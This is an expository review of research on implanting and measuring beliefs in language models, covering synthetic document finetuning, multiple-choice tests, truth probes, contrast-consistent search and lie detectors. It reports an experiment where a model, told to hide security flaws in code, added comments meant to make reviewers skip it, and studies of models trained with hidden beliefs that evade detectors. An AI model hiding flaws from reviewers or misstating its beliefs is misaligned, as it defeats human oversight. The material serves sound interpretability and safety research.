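The usual method is *synthetic document finetuning*, or SDF, which trains a model on generated documents that treat the chosen claim as true. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes a version developed mainly at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. These are the steps for implanting the claim that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F):

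1. The researchers start with a long description of a world in which the claim is true, and draw a list of key facts from it.
2. For each key fact, a language model lists the kinds of document that might mention it, such as textbooks or news articles, and plans specific documents of each kind.
3. The language model writes the documents, then criticises and revises them so that they agree with the description.
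4. The researchers train the target model to predict the text of about 40,000 of these documents, as if its original training had continued.

The documents are not test questions with answers, so the training doesn't rehearse any one test format.

### Four measures of one belief

Wang and colleagues also described the world in which the true version holds, and used the two descriptions to generate four tests. On each test, a higher score means more agreement with the false claim.

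| Measure | What the model sees | What counts as belief in the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| MCQ Knowledge | A question with four options, which need not include the true version | Choosing the false version |
| MCQ Distinguish | A question with the true and false versions as options | Choosing the false version |
| Open-Ended Belief | A question without options | A reply that a language model judges closer to the false version |
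| Generative Distinguish | Both descriptions, with a request to reason about which is more likely to be true | Favouring the false description |

The first two measures differ only in their options. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.70 in the true answer, 350°F, 0.20 in 450°F, and 0.10 in 250°F, 550°F and 650°F together. Its credence in 450°F becomes 0.67 if the list leaves out 350°F, but 0.22 if the options are 350°F and 450°F. If this model always picked its most probable option, it would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

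The main tests used Claude 3.5 Haiku and three kinds of false claim: events after the model's training data ended, earlier events, and egregious falsehoods such as the cake temperature. Training raised the scores for every kind of claim on both multiple-choice measures and the open question. But the untrained model already scored above the 25% expected from random choice on MCQ Knowledge, which Wang and colleagues attribute to clues in the questions. It also sometimes scored high on MCQ Distinguish for recent events, because the true versions were surprising. For example, the US president had announced a $500 billion AI project, and the false version made it $5 billion. A model that had heard of neither could reasonably prefer the smaller figure, so a high score on such a claim need not come from the training.

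The open question has a different weakness. When asked about events, the trained model declined to answer about 20% of the time and the untrained model about 50%, because the events seemed to fall after their training data ended. The scores exclude these refusals, so the two models' scores are based on different sets of replies.

Generative Distinguish was the hardest test for the implanted claims. Scores fell steadily as the claims became less plausible. When the model saw both descriptions, it often recognised the truth about the egregious claims. Telling the model that it had just learned something false lowered the scores slightly.

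Wang and colleagues also tested a model without the training by putting the false description in its system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation). Prompting worked at least as well as training for plausible claims, but much worse for egregious ones.

### Scores from a model that is only pretending

A system prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, so if a prompt alone produces a high score, one can argue that the measure gives a false positive, because the model may only be following instructions. This argument is strongest against the multiple-choice measures, where the prompted model scored higher than it did in free text. Even on egregious claims, the prompted model scored about 70% on MCQ Distinguish.

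An independent replication tested the argument with a false claim about honey spoiling. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, scored between 48% and 78% on the four measures after training on 10,000 documents. A copy without this training, given the claim in its system prompt, scored poorly on every measure except MCQ Knowledge. But when prompted to pretend the claim was true, this copy scored 100% on all four measures, and almost as high when also told to reason from first principles.

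That result also weakens the case against multiple choice in particular, since pretending fooled the free-text measures just as completely. There are other reasons to keep the multiple-choice questions:

- A prompted model's high score isn't always a false positive. If someone tells a model about an event after its training data ended, accepting their word is a reasonable way to form a belief.
- A low score is informative. A model that can't pick the false version from a list without the true one has probably not learned the claim.
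- No grader has to interpret the reply, and a forced choice leaves fewer refusals and ambiguous replies to discard.
- The probabilities behind the choice carry information that a model's own report may miss. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found that the untrained model's probability for the false option in MCQ Distinguish explained close to 60% of the variation in how well claims took hold, on most measures. Its own plausibility ratings from 1 to 10 predicted this less well.

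The false positive may rarely arise outside experiments, because ordinary models aren't instructed to pretend. This is a fair defence when someone tests a model as they find it, but a weaker one when a researcher repeatedly adjusts a training method to raise the scores, because the adjustments might teach the model to pretend.

Asking questions where pretending could cause harm might help distinguish belief from pretence. The replication tried this with the false claim that undiluted bleach is a good sports drink, using questions from users who planned to drink it. A model that was only pretending to believe the claim should stop to prevent harm. But models sometimes give harmful answers inside scenarios they recognise as fictional, so the risk of harm doesn't reliably stop them from pretending.

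### Use, challenge and debate

Slocum and colleagues test whether a model uses a claim in related tasks, defends it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents true statements. They call this *belief depth*. They implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B.

| Class | Example of a false claim |
|---|---|
| After the training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
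| Before the training data ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |

They compared SDF with the most convincing of 20 system prompts and with AlphaEdit, which edits a model's weights directly to replace one association with another. Their version of SDF mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text, which made the model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

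Slocum and colleagues used three tests to look for the claim's effects without asking about it directly. For the cake claim, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules about heat in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The last task is a *Fermi estimate*, a rough calculation from several assumptions. It depends on the claim because hotter ovens wear out sooner. A language model judged whether each reply was closer to the false version of the claim or the true one, and they left out the ambiguous replies.

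Both the SDF models and the prompted ones used most of the claims in these tasks, but they used the egregious ones less often. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly didn't use the claims. Checking whether a model relies on a claim in practical work therefore distinguishes trained models from prompted ones no better than a multiple-choice question does.

The SDF and prompted models differed more clearly when challenged. In one test, Slocum and colleagues told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. The SDF models' scores fell only slightly, but the prompted models' fell substantially. In another, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim over four turns. The SDF models usually held their position and often tried to persuade Claude, whereas the prompted models often gave in. Models told to pretend also did badly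 when they had to scrutinise their reasoning, unlike in the honey replication. That replication used different claims and prompts, so models may keep up a pretence under some challenges but not others.

A model that gives in when challenged may still have believed the claim. Someone who has read a single report of an event may be nearly certain of it and still change their mind when a second source contradicts the first. The challenges measure how firmly a model holds a claim, which is different from how confident it was beforehand.

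Slocum and colleagues tested six implanted claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, with up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. No method of extending the reasoning consistently weakened the claims, and the model reversed its initial position in at most 10% of cases. In one example, its output mentioned that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still concluded with 450°F.

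A further experiment by Slocum and colleagues makes it less likely that SDF merely teaches a model to pretend. When they labelled every training document as false, the training became less effective only for the egregious claims. But when they instead trained the model on conversations in which the system prompt told it to pretend, then removed that prompt for the test, the model did not assert the false claim.

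### The model with two laws of gravity

The inverse-cube claim produced the clearest conflict between formats. Under the true law, tripling the distance between two bodies reduces the force to 1/9, and under an inverse-cube law to 1/27. Slocum and colleagues report that their trained model used the cube law to solve physics problems. But when they showed it a text that stated the cube law and asked what was false, it correctly identified that law as the error.

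The second question assumes that the text contains a mistake, and this alone could produce the answer. Suppose a text makes four independent claims, and a model has a credence of 0.80 in the cube law and 0.99 in each of the other three. If it learns that exactly one claim is false, its probability that the cube law is the false one should be

(0.20 × 0.99³) / (0.20 × 0.99³ + 3 × 0.80 × 0.01 × 0.99²) = 0.89

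So a model could sincerely give the cube law a probability of 80% and still name it as the mistake, because it finds the other listed claims even more credible. The reverse happens when a list leaves out the truth and the model picks the best of several poor options.

That explanation does not cover a similar result from Wang and colleagues. Their version of Claude 3.5 Haiku also used the cube law to solve a physics problem, but rejected the law in Generative Distinguish, which presents the two laws side by side without assuming that either is wrong. If the model's credences had favoured the true law throughout, it should have used that law in the physics problem, because an answer based on the cube law is right only if the cube law is true. Unless the model treated the problem as fiction, its two answers are inconsistent.

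The prompts most likely led the model to draw on different information. A physics problem calls for a formula, and training had made the cube law the one it produced most readily. The comparison showed the model the true law and its supporting details, which may have helped it recognise that law. Wang and colleagues loosely define belief as behaving consistently with a claim in a wide range of contexts. By that definition, this model only partly believes the cube law, and a researcher who used just one of the tests would report either full belief or none.

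Another of their experiments looks similar but needn't involve any inconsistency. They trained a model on the false claim that human reviewers skip any code below a comment such as "ignore the below code". They then used a system prompt to instruct the model to hide security flaws in the programs it wrote. The model sometimes added such comments, although its Generative Distinguish score for the claim was close to zero. Adding a comment has almost no downside, so even a credence of 0.05 could justify it. Acting on a claim is therefore weak evidence of believing it when the action has little downside and could help.

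### Scoring a truth probe on two statements

Slocum and colleagues also used truth probes, which classify statements as true or false from a model's activations. They trained a probe on unrelated questions. They then turned each two-option question about the implanted claims into two statements, one with the true answer and one with the false. They counted a belief as implanted only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true statement as false.

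The probe scores each statement separately, so the contrast between the two statements comes from this rule. Suppose the probe gives 0.91 to "Cakes bake at 450°F" and 0.60 to "Cakes bake at 350°F", with a cut-off of 0.5. Both statements count as true, so the rule finds no implanted belief. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test but also compared the two scores in each pair. Here, that comparison would show that the model favours 450°F. A model that has learned the new claim without giving up the old one could therefore pass the comparison but fail the rule.

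For most claims outside the egregious class, the probe classified both the SDF models and the prompted models as having the false belief. The prompted models often gave up their claims when challenged, so classifying them this way is a false positive by the same standard used to fault the multiple-choice measures.

Slocum and colleagues therefore tried a stricter test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single model, and included 20 facts it already knew in the test. For each of these 60 subjects, they trained a probe to separate true statements from false ones on the other 59, then tested it on the one left out. In the model trained with SDF, the probes detected none of the false claims about events after the training data ended, and missed three of the five about earlier events. They detected the subtle and egregious false claims.

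A probe may flag an implanted claim as false even if the model believes it. The probe had partly learned to detect how ordinary a text seemed, and the synthetic documents used more words of surprise than normal web text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) show in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in a model's activations, from which researchers can identify the subject. A probe might detect these traces instead of falsehood. The 20 implanted true facts reduce this risk, because a probe that only detected synthetic training would classify them as false too.

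### Facts supplied in the prompt

SDF requires a new round of training for every set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe whatever fact appeared between special tags in its prompt. They trained it on documents about many false facts, placing each document's fact in the tags before it, and tested the model on facts not used in training. Their *belief rate* is the share of replies that follow the fact without citing the prompt as its source, either in the reply or in the model's reasoning.

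On simple questions, the rate in Qwen3-8B rose from 0.09 without the training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. But when a user twice told the trained model that it was wrong, it kept to the false fact in only 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Models trained on one fact by ordinary SDF kept to it more often.

The rule about citing the prompt can decide the result. The larger Qwen3.6-27B followed the facts in about 90% of its replies, but it did so without mentioning their source in no more than 20%. Sutradhar and Roger treat the rest as following the tag, because they want the model to use a fact as if it were its own knowledge. But people also name the source of things they believe, so the 20% may understate belief, and the 90% probably overstates it. Some questions also invited the model to play along, such as one that asked for the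 gap in years between Facebook's launch and Python's invention "based on this account".

Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for following the facts without citing them. This raised the belief rate, but they caution that the reward may have taught the model to hide the source without changing what it believed. So they also used a *Jacobian lens* to decode the model's activations into words, and counted terms such as "false" and "mistaken". Just after a false fact, the original model averaged 0.53 such terms among the ten strongest at each layer. The model trained on documents alone averaged 0.01, about the same as after a true fact. However, the training also lowered the count for false statements outside the tags, from 1.74 to about 0.3, so it may partly have suppressed the model's signal of falsehood in general.

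Implanting one claim can also change how a model judges things the training documents never mentioned. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various people, places and objects were "real" or "fictional" and rescaled the probabilities of those two words to sum to one. The table shows the average probability of "real".

| Model | Real things | Well-known fiction | Newly invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
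| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| SDF on one fact (average of 25 models) | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Trained to use facts in the prompt | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

After SDF on a single false fact, the models gave about a one-in-three chance that an invented mineral or river was real. A higher score for the implanted claim could therefore come partly from a greater tendency to accept unfamiliar claims in general. To separate these effects, a researcher can use the same format to ask about false claims that the training documents did not cover and check whether those scores rise too.

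## Evidence from the model's internal activations

A truth probe reads a model's activations, so the model does not have to choose from a list or put an answer into words. But researchers still choose the false statements that the probe learns to separate from true ones, the labels it can assign, and often the rival answers whose scores they compare. Changing any of these alternatives can change the belief they attribute to the model, even when its weights and activations stay the same.

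### Training a truth probe

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes the usual procedure for collecting activations. Researchers label a set of statements true or false and run each one through the language model. At every layer, the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The researchers pick a layer and save the activations at the last token, because only those can reflect the whole statement. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so in "Canberra is the capital of Australia", the activations at "Canberra" cannot reflect anything that follows.

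The probe receives the saved numbers but not the text. A linear probe computes

score = σ(θ · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, θ is a list of weights and b is a constant. The term θ · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts θ and b until true statements score close to 1 and false ones close to 0. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends on how far along it a statement lies.

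Suppose the invented model has only two activations, and training gives θ = (2, −1) and b = 0. The statement that Canberra is the capital produces the activations (1.5, 0.7), so its total is 2.3 and its score is 0.91. The same statement about Sydney produces (0.4, 1.2), so its total is −0.4 and its score is 0.40. The two scores add up to 1.31, and nothing in the training discourages a sum above 1.

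The features a probe must detect depend on the false statements in its training set. Levinstein and Herrmann used Azaria and Mitchell's datasets, which include false statements such as "Rome is the name of a country" and a claim that hyenas live in fresh water. A probe could learn to classify such sentences as false because they are odd. That would not help it identify Canberra rather than Sydney as Australia's capital, since both answers make an ordinary sentence.

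Negated statements revealed a problem of this kind in Levinstein and Herrmann's probes for LLaMA 30B, an open model. The probes classified 81 to 83% of scientific statements correctly, although they had been trained only on other subjects. On negated versions of these statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41%. That is below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, but above the roughly 18% expected from a probe that ignored negation completely, which would be right only where it had been wrong about the original statement. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy only to between 53 and 60%.

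A probe that ignores negation gives similar scores to a statement and its negation. Li and colleagues found a comparable incoherence in models' yes/no answers, but the incoherence in the probe's scores may come entirely from the probe rather than the model.

#### Taking the contrast from rival answers

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, takes the contrast from within each question instead. The model sees a question with its options, and Dingeto records the activations at the end of each option. The direction is the average, over questions that the model answers correctly, of

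activations at the right option − mean activations at the wrong options

For a new question, the option that lies furthest along this direction counts as the one the model recognises.

Any effect that is the same for every option, such as an effect of the question's subject, cancels out. The method therefore shows only how the options compare with each other. It always picks one, even if the model knows nothing about the subject or the list omits the right answer. On questions that the models did not know, the pick was right 28 to 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A researcher who looked only at the pick could not tell whether the model knew the answer or was guessing.

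### Contrast-consistent search

Probes trained on labels learn from what people think is true, and people may be wrong or not know. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which tries to do without labels by searching for a direction whose scores are coherent.

For each yes/no question, they wrote one text that answers "yes" and another that answers "no", then recorded the model's activations for both. The most obvious difference between the texts is the answer word itself. To remove it, they subtracted the average activations of all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and did the same for the "no" texts. They then looked for the θ and b that minimise the following loss, averaged over the questions:

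loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

Here p(yes) and p(no) are the probe's scores for the two texts. The first term is zero when the scores sum to one. A probe that scored every text 0.5 would also meet this condition, so the second term penalises such scores.

| p(yes) | p(no) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
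| 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.023 | 0.123 | 0.145 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The scores of 0.80 and 0.35 break the rules of probability, yet they have a lower loss than the coherent 0.60 and 0.40. The search therefore favours extreme scores even when the model is unsure. A CCS score of 0.95 may identify the answer the model leans towards, but it is poor evidence that the model's credence is 0.95.

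Burns and colleagues answered each question by averaging p(yes) and 1 − p(no), which gives 0.725 for the third row. They treated an average above 0.5 as one answer and an average below it as the other. The loss does not determine which end of the direction represents truth, so they used whichever labelling of the two answers was more accurate.

Across ten sets of questions and five older models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for a bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on that model did not fall. This was the most promising result because it suggested that CCS could recover correct answers from a model's activations even when the model's own answers are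 wrong.

CCS depends on the choice of alternatives even more explicitly than an ordinary probe does. Burns and colleagues say that any two mutually exclusive answers can replace "yes" and "no", and they used "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. But Sydney and Melbourne are also mutually exclusive answers, and Maya's credences in them are only 0.30 and 0.05. A search that pushed these credences to sum to one would treat the question as a forced choice between the two cities.

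#### Other features that satisfy the loss

Burns and colleagues expected few features besides truth to be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss cannot single truth out. Take any feature of a question that is either present or absent, such as having an even number of letters. Let f be 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent, and set p(yes) = f and p(no) = 1 − f. The loss is then

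[f − (1 − (1 − f))]² + min{f, 1 − f}² = 0 + 0

so a probe for even numbers of letters does as well as a perfect probe for truth. The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that the search will find them, or that a linear probe can express them.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what the search finds in practice. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and trained probes on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, the rate for guessing. In many runs, CCS instead separated the two words perfectly. Other runs, which differed only in their random starting values, did not.

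In the next experiment, the prompts also included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A probe could do this by detecting whether Alice's word matches the answer being tested, so the result does not prove that the probe found her belief. In a subtler version, example answers showed Alice misclassifying texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies but classified texts on other subjects well.

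The consistency rule may contribute little even when the method works. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which activations vary most, does not use that rule. When Burns and colleagues applied it to the differences between the paired texts, it still reached 70.1% accuracy, close to the 71.2% of CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods also agree on individual questions more often than their accuracies alone would predict. On this evidence, both methods find the most prominent difference that remains between the texts, which is sometimes that one is true and the other false. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann had already found CCS probes whose scores did not correlate with truth.

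*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) starts from this diagnosis and tries to keep prominent features other than knowledge from misleading the search. Subtracting the averages removes the difference between "yes" and "no", but the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge. Better normalisation could deal with "Banana" and "Shed", but it is less clear how it could deal with Alice, because anyone's beliefs can be consistent. Features that represent what people think are useful to a model that predicts text by people with many different opinions, and Farquhar and colleagues expect that adding more consistency rules will not separate such features from the model's own knowledge.

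### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Instead of classifying single statements, a researcher can check whether a score puts right answers above wrong ones. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge in this way and use it to ask whether models know more than they express. For one question and one method of scoring answers,

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

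K is 1 if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and a tie counts as a failure. The definition applies to any scoring method, so it can be used to compare a probe directly with a model's output probabilities.

Gekhman and colleagues asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B) roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They took the wrong answers from each model's own output, using its most likely reply and 1,000 more sampled at a temperature of 1. They added the reference answer when it was not among these replies, which happened for 64% of the questions. Another language model judged which answers were right.

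Each answer received four scores. Three use the model's output: the probability of the answer string, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability of "True" when the model judges the answer. The fourth comes from a linear probe on the activations for the question and answer together. The probe was trained on other questions, using pairs of a right answer that the model had given and a wrong one it had produced at a high temperature.

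The probe had a higher average K than any of the three output scores for every model and question type. The relative gap between the probe and the best output score averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the reference answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked it above every wrong answer when it was added.

The gap shows that the activations contain information that these three scores miss, but it is weaker evidence that the model "knows" 40% more than it can express. The probe was trained on examples labelled for correctness and the output scores were not, so some of the gap may come from what the probe learned in training. Gekhman and colleagues' definition of hidden knowledge also requires the probe to beat every possible score based on output probabilities, but they tested only three. Comparing the probe with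 a trained combination of output scores would be fairer.

#### The same model with easier wrong answers

K depends on which wrong answers are in the set. Gekhman and colleagues give Gemma's scores for the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Answer | Correct? | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | 0.980 | 0.465 |
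| Volvo | yes | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW | no | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW engines | no | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two right and four wrong answers make eight right-wrong pairs. P(True) scores "Volvo Buses" higher than three of the wrong answers and level with the fourth, "BMW Group", but it scores "Volvo" higher than only two. K, the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher, is therefore 5/8, or 0.63. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, so its K is 1.

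If "BMW" and "BMW Group" are left out, both right answers have a higher P(True) than both remaining wrong ones, so K rises from 0.63 to 1 without any change in the model. The gap between the probe and P(True), which was the evidence of hidden knowledge, also disappears. Adding easy wrong answers inflates K too. If four irrelevant companies with a P(True) near zero were added to the original six answers, 13 of the 16 pairs would be ranked correctly, and K would be 0.81.

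Gekhman and colleagues sampled wrong answers from the model because companies picked at random would mostly be easy to reject. The sampled answers make the test harder, but they differ between models. A model that produces "BMW" and "BMW Group" must reject more plausible alternatives than one whose mistakes are absurd. Scoring methods can therefore be compared on the same model, but the difference between Gemma's 57% and Llama's 14% may partly reflect differences in their wrong answers.

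A perfect K also does not show how high the scores are. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe would classify every answer in the table as wrong, including "Volvo Buses", while P(True) would accept two BMW answers along with both Volvo ones. The probe seems better at distinguishing Volvo from BMW, but neither column is a plausible set of credences.

### Allowing a third label

A probe with only the labels "true" and "false" cannot show that a model has no view. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) adds the label "neither" for statements where the model has too little support for either the statement or its negation. Having too little support is different from being evenly divided. A model might be evenly divided on a statement about a familiar city because it has strong but conflicting evidence, while it has no evidence about a city it has never encountered.

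For the third kind of statement, they invented names that should not occur in any training text, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They combined these statements with true and false ones about cities, medicines and word meanings, and included negated versions. They tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

One method trains three linear probes, each of which separates one class of statements (true, false or neither) from the other two. Each probe uses all the tokens of a statement instead of only the last. A softmax then turns the three outputs into probabilities that sum to one.

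Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also gave ordinary two-label probes a way to abstain. They used *conformal prediction*, a procedure that returns a set of labels designed to include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. If the set contained both labels or neither label, they counted it as "neither". Even so, the two-label probes often confidently classified the statements about invented things as true or false. These probes also did worse than the three-label method on ordinary statements about subjects they hadn't been trained on.

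Much can depend on the third label, "neither". Suppose a statement about Staakess gets raw scores of 1 for "true", 0 for "false" and 3 for "neither".

| Labels allowed | True | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.73 | 0.27 | |
| Three | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.84 |

The odds of true against false are 2.7 to 1 in both rows, as independence of irrelevant alternatives requires. But a researcher with a cut-off of 0.7 would attribute a belief about an imaginary city in the first case and no belief in the second. (Real two-label probes learn their own weights, so adding a label would usually change the odds too.)

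Asking the models in words did not solve the problem. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad posed each statement as a multiple-choice question, the models tended to overuse one label. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, chose "false" too often.

In the three-label probes, the directions for truth and falsehood were closer to independent than to exact opposites. If they were exact opposites, a low score for "true" would be equivalent to a high score for "false", and one axis would be enough. The finding supports treating evidence against a claim as different from a lack of evidence for it.

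It is less certain that the third probe detects a lack of knowledge. All the "neither" statements contain invented names, so the probe might respond to unfamiliar strings of letters instead. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that these statements need further validation as stand-ins for real gaps in knowledge. Claims about events after a model's training data ended would be a good test, because they can contain familiar names and the model could not have learned whether they are true.

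### The surviving-belief margin

Choosing the rival statement is easier after researchers implant a false claim, because the true version is the obvious comparison. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, use probe scores to measure how far the truth still outranks the claim:

margin = (mean score of true statements − mean score of implanted statements) / standard deviation on unrelated prompts

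The statements in both groups concern the same fact. A large positive margin means that the true version still scores much higher, and a negative margin means that the implanted version now scores higher. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call the post-training margin the *surviving belief* in the true fact.

Suppose the standard deviation is 1, the true statements average 2.1 and the implanted ones average 0.6. The margin is then 1.5. It would also be 1.5 if the averages were −0.4 and −1.9, although a probe with a cut-off of zero would class both versions as false. The margin compares two claims, like the odds in a two-option question, and does not show whether the model accepts either. Slocum and colleagues' rule for implanted facts also takes the cut-off into account, requiring the two statements to fall on opposite sides of it.

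#### Surviving belief and misalignment

Training a model on harmful material about a narrow subject can make it behave harmfully on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested whether training on false but harmless material has the same effect when the model does not believe it. They chose 12 recent facts for which Qwen3.6-27B clearly preferred the true version, and trained a separate copy to assert the false version of each. After training, every copy asserted its false version when asked.

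The copies with larger margins gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. But a claim about Pluto caused more misalignment than its margin predicted.

Twelve is a small number of facts, and they may differ in other ways that affect misalignment. A second comparison partly addresses this by keeping the fact fixed and changing how the training text presents it. One version told the model to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. The other described a world in which the fact was true, including the consequences. The second version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and most of its margins were below zero. But the margin alone does not explain the effect, because misalignment also rose more slowly with the margin in these models. Two copies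 with the same margin could therefore differ in misalignment.

#### Conflicting readings of the same models

The methods conflicted more sharply in an earlier experiment in the same study. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, at five levels of wrongness. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst.

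The trained models wrote wrong answers in free text, but when given a list of options, they still assigned higher probabilities to the right ones. The more wrong the training answers had been, the less clearly the probe separated answers of that kind from true ones. A researcher could therefore use free text or the probe to argue that the models believed the false answers, and use multiple-choice probabilities to argue the opposite.

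The two experiments also found opposite relationships between misalignment and how clearly the probe separated truth from falsehood. Misalignment was greatest where the separation was clearest across the 12 facts, but where it was least clear across the levels of wrongness. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute misalignment in both cases to inconsistency between what a model asserts and what it represents. If they are right, a low margin after training does not always show that the model has consistently adopted the new claim.

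### From a probe score to a credence

Many probes draw a boundary between true and false statements, and their raw score is a distance from that boundary. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that converting this distance to a number between 0 and 1 does not make it a probability. A score of 0.5 could come from a model that is unsure, or from a probe that cannot tell the two kinds of statement apart.

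Researchers can calibrate a probe's scores, but the result depends on which statements they include and on labels supplied by people. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example of the false statement "The city of Bissau is in Congo." If the model never learned where Bissau is, the label still trains the probe to output "false", so the result reflects the researchers' knowledge of Bissau rather than the model's.

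A probe can also pick up information that plays no part in the model's answers. Activations carry many features of a text, and a classifier trained on them can use any that happen to correlate with truth. To test whether the direction a probe finds affects the model's output, researchers can shift the activations along it and measure how the output changes. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did this with the beginnings of statements, such as "The city of Riga is in". They compared the change in the log-probability of the correct ending with the change for a random ending of the same length, because a shift that affected both equally would have nothing to do with truth.

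At the strongest setting, the standardised effect was 0.44 for the "true" direction of the three-label method and 0.16 for a probe based on the difference between average activations. A two-label probe that accounts for negation reached 0.41, but it classified statements from new subjects poorly. So a direction can affect a model's output without being a reliable sign of truth. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) therefore requires a belief representation to be accurate, coherent and uniform, as well as used by the model.

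Probe scores are most informative when compared with one another. A score of 0.91 for "Canberra is the capital of Australia" does not establish that the model's credence in that statement is 0.91. But if a probe scores right answers above wrong ones on subjects it wasn't trained on, the activations contain something related to truth. If researchers apply the same probe to a pair of statements before and after further training of the model, a change in the difference between the two scores shows that the training altered the activations the probe uses. The training may also have altered the model's credences, or it may have altered only a feature that used to accompany them.

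In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) ran a harder test of lie detectors, using 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs that differ from what they say. Cooney checked these beliefs against the models' written reasoning and their behaviour on new tasks. Two activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities had worked on models prompted to lie, and worked better on more capable ones, but all three did much worse on the 13 trained models. A language model that judged the written reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

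## How conflicting attributions are interpreted and reconciled

When one format suggests that a model believes a claim and another suggests that it doesn't, there are four ways to read the conflict. The model may have one credence that the formats measure with error. Its credences may be relative to the alternatives, in which case both results can be right. The methods may fail to measure credences even if the model has them. Or the model may have no single belief on the matter, only tendencies to give certain answers in certain formats.

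### One credence, measured with error

Smolin and Wilder (2026) provide the best evidence for a single credence. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, they treat belief as a hidden number, z, and test whether z predicts many different answers.

They used three settings with 500 cases each, and asked 16 questions about one uncertain event in every case. The event might be that a patient has chronic kidney disease, that a certain player is the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, or that one group in a social science experiment scored higher than another. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. For decisions with two options, they assume that

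log-odds of acting = a + b × (log-odds of z)

where a and b depend only on the prompt and z only on the case. Suppose a prompt tells the model to act if the probability is above 1/3, and the fitted values are a = 1.39 and b = 2. The model then acts half the time when z is 1/3, 80% of the time when z is 0.5 and 20% of the time when z is 0.2.

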